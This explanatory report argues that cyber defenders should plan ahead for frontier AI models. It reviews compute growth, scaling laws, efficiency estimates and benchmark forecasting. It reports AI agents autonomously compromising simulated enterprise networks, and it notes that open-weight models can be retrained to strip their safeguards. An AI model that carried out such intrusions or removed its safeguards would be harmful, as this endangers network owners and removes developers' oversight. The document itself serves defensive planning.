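# Planning security for fast-growing frontier AI capabilities as compute scales

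## The planning problem and the argument for looking ahead

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models to answer questions, write software and do research, but the models can now also find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Security planning for frontier AI means deciding which defences a system will need against attackers who use such models, and by when. This is hard because developers release new models every few months, while many defences take years to build. A defence designed against today's models may therefore face much stronger ones by the time it is finished.

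### Models, tokens and agents

Most frontier models are large language models. Each consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the program's output for any input. Developers set the weights by training. A computer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The result is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and, with enough hardware, run the model.

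Inference means running a trained model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and processing each token takes computation, so engineers usually measure inference compute in tokens. The amount of compute used affects both the model's performance and the cost of running it. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million English words) and found that performance was still rising at that limit. Two attackers using the same model may therefore pose quite different threats if their budgets differ.

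An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with software tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model acts on the result, which it receives as text. This repeats until the model finishes the task or uses up its budget. Breaking into a network takes many such steps, so most of the evidence on attack skill is about agents.

"Frontier" is a relative label. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could do before.

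### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system's code or configuration that an attacker can use to gain access, and an exploit is the code that does so. When a vendor learns of a flaw, it usually issues a patch, a software update that removes it. A flaw with no fix is called a zero-day, and one for which the vendor has issued a fix is called a known or n-day vulnerability, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, so attackers can still use known flaws against the rest. According to the NCSC, attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and it expected AI to shorten that interval.

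Frontier models affect both sides of that race. Singapore's CSA, in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), wrote that they can "reportedly" cut the time for finding a flaw and building an exploit from months to hours, repeating a claim it had not measured itself. Vendors can use the same models to find flaws in their own products before attackers do, but every flaw they find means another patch for someone to install. The Record reported in May 2026 that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools expose decades-old weaknesses in code.

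Model weights need protection too. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without those controls. Others can retrain it to get round its built-in safeguards, and nobody can contain it after release, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out in *Beyond the binary*. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would have much the same freedom.

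### Who has to plan, and how long defences take

Most defenders are ordinary organisations, such as hospitals and manufacturers. They buy their software and learn what a new model can do when everyone else does. Governments guard their own networks and are responsible for critical infrastructure such as power and transport. Some also test models, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes trials of frontier models in the defence of public-sector systems. AI developers have to guard their weights and internal systems, and they see their next model before anyone outside does. They may still not prepare early, because in 2025 the NCSC saw a risk that developers competing for the market would put release dates ahead of security.

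AI companies can release new models much faster than governments can build national cyber defences. Cyber Shield, a British project to build automated cyber defence on a national scale, is a five-year programme, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the agency's November 2026 report by the trade association techUK. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol in July, through GPT-6 Astra, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates to mid-November. That took about four months, or one-fifteenth of the length of Cyber Shield.

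The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because a five-year programme delivers some of its parts before it ends. The British government has put £60 million into a first phase of Cyber Shield, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The new model versions did bring a large gain in skill, at least in the laboratory, though a new version number does not always mean one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to get through a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, while both of its successors got through, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

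Smaller projects are slow as well. Many organisations want a security operations centre, a team with the systems to watch a network for intruders and respond. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, called setting one up "typically a lengthy (and often expensive) process", according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Before the team can act, lawyers and managers have to agree on policies, and engineers have to export data from live systems to a new platform. Chismon also thought that organisational politics held back the use of AI in defence more than technology did. Unlike an attacker, who can use an agent without caring what it breaks, a defender first has to show that the automated action will not harm the business. Better models would not obviously make that faster.

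### How official thinking moved, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the British authorities saw no need to plan around models that did not exist. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered a two-year period that ended in January 2026, but it still shows where official thinking started. The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected the clearest gains in deception, such as phishing messages without the usual spelling mistakes. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) and novices none. It thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, described the change as "evolutionary, not revolutionary" in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's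 *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*.

The reasoning behind that forecast is now more interesting than the forecast itself. In 2024 the NCSC believed attackers were limited by their access to good training data, expertise and money. It judged that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations, and that established criminal groups were likely to have enough data and resources to benefit somewhat. It saw a "realistic possibility" that these limits would matter less as more sophisticated models spread. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period, and asked readers to keep that assumption under review. A reader who forgot the assumption would not have known if the forecast no longer applied.

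By May 2025 the NCSC had come to see keeping pace with frontier AI as almost certainly critical to resilience for the coming decade, and it warned that "technical surprise is likely". But it still considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to be needed throughout.

Measurements of the models then began to shape planning advice. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and that the duration of some cyber tasks they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It explicitly cautioned that the findings were not a prediction. Four months later two British ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, told business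 leaders in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before, and that everyone should expect a rapid rise over the next year and "plan accordingly". The ministers did not say that the December figure measured the duration of tasks, and "capability" itself has no unit in which a doubling could be observed.

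In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies added in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that risk assumptions can become outdated "in months, not years". By November the NCSC thought AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on national infrastructure by 2028. Its view on whether AI had created new ways to attack had hardly changed since 2024. Richard Horne, Cameron's successor, still said it had not. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying the danger was that attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale once unimaginable.

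The sharpest revision came on 1 December 2026, when Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). By that rule, the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025 is due for review. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own. He did not claim that they could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. His statement therefore makes the 2025 judgement about advanced attacks look much less secure, but does not contradict it.

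Haigh also asked organisations to prepare for open models that did not yet exist. AISI had estimated that open-weight releases trail the frontier by four to six months, and he inferred that open models with skills comparable to those of the Astra models would probably be available during 2027.

### The argument in five premises

Officials have mostly issued this advice without fully explaining the reasoning. Two terms help explain it. The availability lag is the time from a capability's first appearance in a released frontier model until attackers can use it without the developer's controls. Lead time is the time a defender needs to get a measure working after deciding on it. Each premise of the argument below is followed by the condition that would make it false.

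1. The compute behind successive frontier models keeps growing. This is false if shortages of money, chips or electricity, or a decision by developers or governments, bring the growth to a halt.
2. More compute yields more capability. A series of models that used far more compute and did no better on difficult tasks would refute this.
3. General capability brings skill at attack. The premise fails if models go on improving at software, mathematics and science while their ability to break into systems stands still.
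4. That skill reaches attackers after a delay. If developers could keep it out of attackers' hands for good, this would be false.
5. Important defences take longer to build than that delay. This is false if defenders can put every measure that matters in place within the availability lag.

Conclusion: defenders should plan for models that do not exist yet.

The "should" in the conclusion also depends on the assumption that preparing early prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Few people would dispute this for a hospital or a national grid. But a small firm with good backups and little worth stealing might reasonably decide to wait, even if it accepted all five premises.

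The conclusion follows from the last two premises by simple arithmetic. Let T be the date on which a released frontier model first has some attack capability, A the availability lag, and L the lead time of the defence against it. Attackers have the capability at T + A. A defence begun on date S is ready at S + L, so it is in time only if S + L ≤ T + A, or S ≤ T − (L − A). If L is larger than A, the latest safe starting date falls before T. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes eighteen months and the lag is five. Work then has to begin thirteen months before the model is released, when its developer may well not have started training it.

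Premises 1 to 3 are the reason to expect a succession of such dates. If they were false, a defender who was late once might catch up and then face a roughly constant threat. But a new T keeps arriving while the last project is still under way if the premises hold, so the defender needs a way to estimate how far apart those dates will fall.

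## How fast the compute behind successive models grows

Developers of closed models no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. One way is to count the hardware. Suppose a developer runs n chips, each with a peak speed of p operations per second, for t seconds, and the chips achieve a share u of their peak speed (the utilisation). Then

C = n × p × u × t

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that Colossus, the machine xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and a combined peak speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second in March 2025. At the 40 per cent utilisation they assumed, a 90-day training run (about 7.8 million seconds) on the whole machine would use 2.0 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

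The other way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. For N parameters and D training tokens, the rule is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from.

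Both methods depend on inputs that outsiders often have to guess. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suggested xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates put the figure closer to 10²⁶. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error equals about 17 months of growth.

### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI models and hardware, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. Estimates for individual models are consistent with this rate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ in February 2025. That is a 23-fold rise in 23 months, or 5.1x a year, though two models from different companies are weak evidence for a rate.

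Better machines account for only part of the growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the leading AI supercomputers gained 1.6x a year in number of chips and 1.6x in speed per chip, so their total speed grew about 2.5x a year. The largest company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0x a year when measured in each machine's fastest number format. Developers also lengthened the largest training runs by 1.4x a year. Together, the 3.0x and 1.4x give 4.2x a year, which matches the growth in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite for 2018 to 2024.

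Training runs cannot keep getting longer for long. At that rate, a 90-day run would grow to about eight months in three years, and a developer's rivals would release several models while it ran. If run times stopped growing and the machines' computing power kept growing on trend, training compute would grow about 3x a year instead of 4x or 5x.

Newer figures show that developers are still expanding capacity quickly. Capacity here is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first machine, held the record in November with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that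 OpenAI's total capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

The global supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips.

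### Effective compute

Better algorithms or training data can also let a developer get more out of each operation. If a new method needs a third of the compute an older one needed for the same result, the efficiency gain is 3x. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a fixed base year. Published estimates of the gain range from 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates vary partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

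The most familiar figure is about 3x a year, which Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 using models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stage that has produced many of the recent gains.

A newer estimate of about 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model and fitted the equation

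score = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute adds to the score when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the recipe's contribution. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which models of different sizes shared a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, because the first two Llama families imply gains of 5x and 4x and the third implies 20x, for reasons they could not explain. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

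*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the three estimates, 16x to 60x a year. It measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a given benchmark score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels was 16x a year, and a subjectively weighted mean was 57x. Results for single score levels ranged from 2x to almost 30,000x. These figures describe how fast progress is for followers, who know the result is possible and can train a small model on a stronger one's output (distillation). Commenters objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, move some of the compute from training to inference. The author expected 20x for the following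 year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x, a forecast MIRI also gives.

The catch-up rate helps show how soon a known capability becomes cheap to reproduce, so it is relevant to premise 4. Multiplying it by hardware growth is not a sound way to forecast the frontier, because the first developer to reach a new capability level has no stronger model to copy.

The lower two estimates are better suited to forecasting the frontier. With training compute growing 5x a year, they imply that effective compute grows 15x or 30x a year, or 225x or 900x over two years. The table also shows what happens if training compute grows 2.5x a year, as chip sales do now, or stops growing.

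| Training compute, per year | Efficiency gain, per year | Effective compute after two years | Time to a 225-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 225x | 24 months |
| 5x | 6x | 900x | 19 months |
| 2.5x | 3x | 56x | 32 months |
| 2.5x | 6x | 225x | 24 months |
| 1x | 3x | 9x | 59 months |
| 1x | 6x | 36x | 36 months |

The last column matters more to a planner than the third. The difference between 225x and 900x shifts the date of a given increase by only five months, and halving the growth of training compute shifts it by five to eight months. The full range of 1x to 50x would spread the dates much further.

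The multiplication may be wrong because it assumes that efficiency improves by the same factor at every scale, whether or not compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the reconstructed efficiency gains to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the same holds for frontier models, a halt in hardware growth would also slow efficiency gains, and the rates in the last two rows of the table are too high.

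That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline result. Epoch AI's writer also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily. He guesses that the annual gain, including post-training, is 10x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x.

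### The best model is not always the largest

The measured trend describes the largest training runs, which have not always produced the most capable models, the ones defenders worry about. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5x a year would have meant a factor of 56. Some developers did train much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly outperform their competitors.

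Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods matched the performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

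This counts against premise 1 as a description of the best models between 2023 and 2025, but it gives defenders little reassurance because those models improved anyway. The saving in compute was also probably temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from one per cent of the pre-training budget, it would equal that budget after eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

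The growth rate of 5x "since 2020" is well supported up to early 2025, but for later models it is mostly an extrapolation that outsiders cannot easily check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* acknowledged that Epoch had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch's public record is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly more than Grok 3.

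Total capacity can't replace the missing figures, because developers also use it for other work. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The balance may be shifting further towards inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6x. A planner who tracked only training compute would miss this growth, which lets users run each model for longer on a task.

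### What could slow the growth

Pilz and colleagues considered electricity the most likely constraint. If the trends they measured continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Developers might avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites.

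The power trend has held so far. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Doubling every year from then would give about 950 megawatts in November 2026, when Epoch AI described the largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt.

Chips are scarce too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage would hold back deliveries even if there were enough processors.

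Funding for compute is still available, but more of it is borrowed. In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt, for example, for an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt, and Google gave conditional support to the data-centre loans. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which seems right for the next year or two. But Broadcom and Google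 profit from the same expansion, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them as well as Anthropic.

A slowdown later in the decade is easier to foresee, because part of the leading developers' growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI modelled a case in which they start at 20 per cent and grow 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain 4x annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considered this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It did not predict a sudden stop, since existing chips stay in use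 and new ones keep improving.

Developers or governments could also pause training. If one developer stopped for three months while data centre construction continued, its next model would arrive up to three months late, but the developer would then have more hardware and might catch up. Competitors that did not pause would not be delayed. A defender could count on a longer delay only if the pause covered all the leading developers and also stopped new data centres.

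### What outsiders can watch

Data centres are hard to hide and slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, longer than the eighteen-month security project in the earlier example. It also publishes a dated list of existing and planned sites, including a Google DeepMind site called Goodnight, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion on that schedule would mean a doubling time of about eleven months, compared with seven since 2024. The list may be missing a larger site, and planned dates can slip.

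A site's capacity also roughly limits how large a training run a developer could do there. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent, 90 days on the whole of Colossus 2 at 40 per cent utilisation would yield about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the training compute of Grok 4, and about where growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have led by December 2026. The hardware for a run on that trend therefore exists, but this doesn't show that anyone has carried one out. Colossus 2 serves several customers, and Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

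Company accounts give more frequent evidence, since cloud companies report capital spending every quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also includes an open database of chip sales, updated in late November 2026. If spending, chip sales and construction all slowed for several quarters, a defender would have good reason to expect later dates. A single developer's decision to train a smaller model would be much weaker evidence, as GPT-5 showed.

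## How far compute predicts what a model can do

Premise 2 is that growth in compute makes models more capable, and that growth matters to a defender only if the premise is true. The most precise evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs and then use to predict the results of a larger one. Developers rely on them because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

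### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law for pre-training predicts the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss at that point is −ln p. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

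L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words can reasonably follow the same sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute cannot reduce E, only the other two terms, whose sum is called the reducible loss.

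Since training compute C is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which is a cut of about 30 per cent.

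The total loss falls much less than the reducible part. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as an older model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, as they had expected. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token (the geometric mean) would then rise from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent.

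The law describes models from 2022. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the estimate for Grok 4 is about 850 times higher. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a slightly different trend in their smallest models than in their larger ones. Their fit also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With the corrected exponents, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 per cent instead of 30.

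The original error margins were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a new method of reading the chart and got an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. The main finding, that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate, held in both analyses.

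### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

Newer models owe much of their skill as agents to reinforcement learning, which the 2022 law doesn't cover. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve for it:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved before. R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) and predicted the rest. The results stayed close to the prediction through 100,000 GPU-hours.

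The ceiling on performance depended on the training recipe. For example, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with a small amount of compute did worse with a large amount. An outsider who does not know the recipe therefore cannot know the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to mathematics problems from the same collection the model had trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also looked at other subjects. They trained one copy of an open model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming added. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning, which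 are both needed for hacking.

Cheng and colleagues also compared a curve that levels off with one that keeps rising. Over the first 200 steps the two were often nearly indistinguishable, so a forecaster could not have told from the early data which to expect. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while the other model began to level off.

A forecast that holds for one doubling of compute is useful to a developer halfway through a training run, but it doesn't help a defender much, because compute that grows 5x a year doubles in about five months. If reinforcement-learning compute grew tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch AI cited as possible, it would double in about five weeks.

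### From predicting text to breaking into systems

A defender could learn little about attacks from even a perfect forecast of a model's loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which involves exploits, so a model could become much better at writing exploits while its loss hardly changed. Defenders are worried about a few individual tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, David Owen found in 2024 that compute could predict average performance across a large set of tasks but not performance on individual ones.

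Training in one subject does not reliably improve a model in others. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same mathematics training, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. This result is a reason not to assume that premise 3 always holds. If generally more capable models are also better at attack, one reason may be that developers also train them on programming and computer use.

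A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. After mathematics training, Qwen's success on a reasoning task called BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first try, and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 tries. More often, Cheng and colleagues saw first-try success rise while the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries fell. Most benchmarks report only first-try success, but success over many tries matters more to an attacker who can easily retry.

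### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers described what they called emergent abilities, which seemed to be missing in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Their examples included subtracting three-digit numbers and unscrambling words. If hacking skills appear in the same way, planners can't foresee them from a smooth trend in compute or loss.

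Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a test gives a point only when every digit of an answer is right. A model that usually gets two digits out of three scores little better than one that guesses, and a small improvement makes its score rise sharply. A score that counted correct digits would have risen steadily. The choice of score also matters outside language models. In experiments with two video games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, were much easier to predict than the average game score.

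Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pointed to another cause: the early studies had tested too few models. A smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when only five models are spread over a huge range of compute. When they used 77 models, performance on several supposedly emergent tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would rise sharply. They published their predictions in May 2024, and these also held for models released later, such as Llama 3.1 405B. These results make the best-known examples much less mysterious, but they do not rule out a real jump in some other skill.

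Network attacks are all-or-nothing, because an intruder who fails at the last step does not get the data. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row and a model completes each step with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who gave the first model ten attempts at the whole attack would see no successes about 70 per cent of the time. The tester might well conclude that the model can't carry out the attack, even though it already gets nine out of ten steps right.

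Suppose the failure rate per step starts at 20 per cent and halves every six months. The chance that the whole attack succeeds would start below 0.1 per cent, then reach 3, 19, 44 and 67 per cent at successive six-month marks. A defender who begins an eighteen-month project when that chance reaches 3 per cent would finish when it is 67 per cent. Tracking the individual steps would have given earlier warning, because their failure rate was falling from the start.

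The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model gets only one try at each. If a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can retry each step once, it completes each step 99 per cent of the time, and the same model's chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3 to 72 per cent. This holds only if failures are due to chance and do not alert anyone.

Steps that depend on one another can have the opposite effect. If the model cannot do one of the steps at all, the attack fails every time, however good the model is at the other 31. When a later model learns that step, the success rate jumps, and this jump is real. Testers who score each step separately can at least see which one the model cannot do.

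### Forecasting from benchmarks instead of compute

Ruan and colleagues called their method observational scaling because it uses published results from existing models instead of new training runs. They looked for a few underlying numbers that would account for most of the differences between models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Three numbers accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent by itself.

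Within a family of models that share a training recipe, these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

Here S is the model's capability, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between model families. One developer may need far more compute than another to reach the same S. But a forecaster who knows S can use a sigmoid curve to predict the model's score on another task without knowing its family. Ruan and colleagues found that S predicted the scores of stronger models much better than compute did.

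The researchers also tested the method on two collections of agent tasks. They set aside the best models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from weaker models. Programming ability counted heavily in both predictions. The results partly support the first half of premise 3, because agent skill rose with general capability. However, both collections test general agent skill and were not designed to measure hacking.

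A drawback for planning is that the method does not work on models that do not exist yet, because a forecaster has to test a model on the standard benchmarks before predicting what else it can do.

### A common scale for capability

Forecasting future models requires a capability score that stays comparable over many years. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues got round this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale, in the work that also produced the 6x estimate of efficiency gains. Their formula is

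score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 per cent on it. The slope reflects how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the formula can compare two models that have never taken the same one. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

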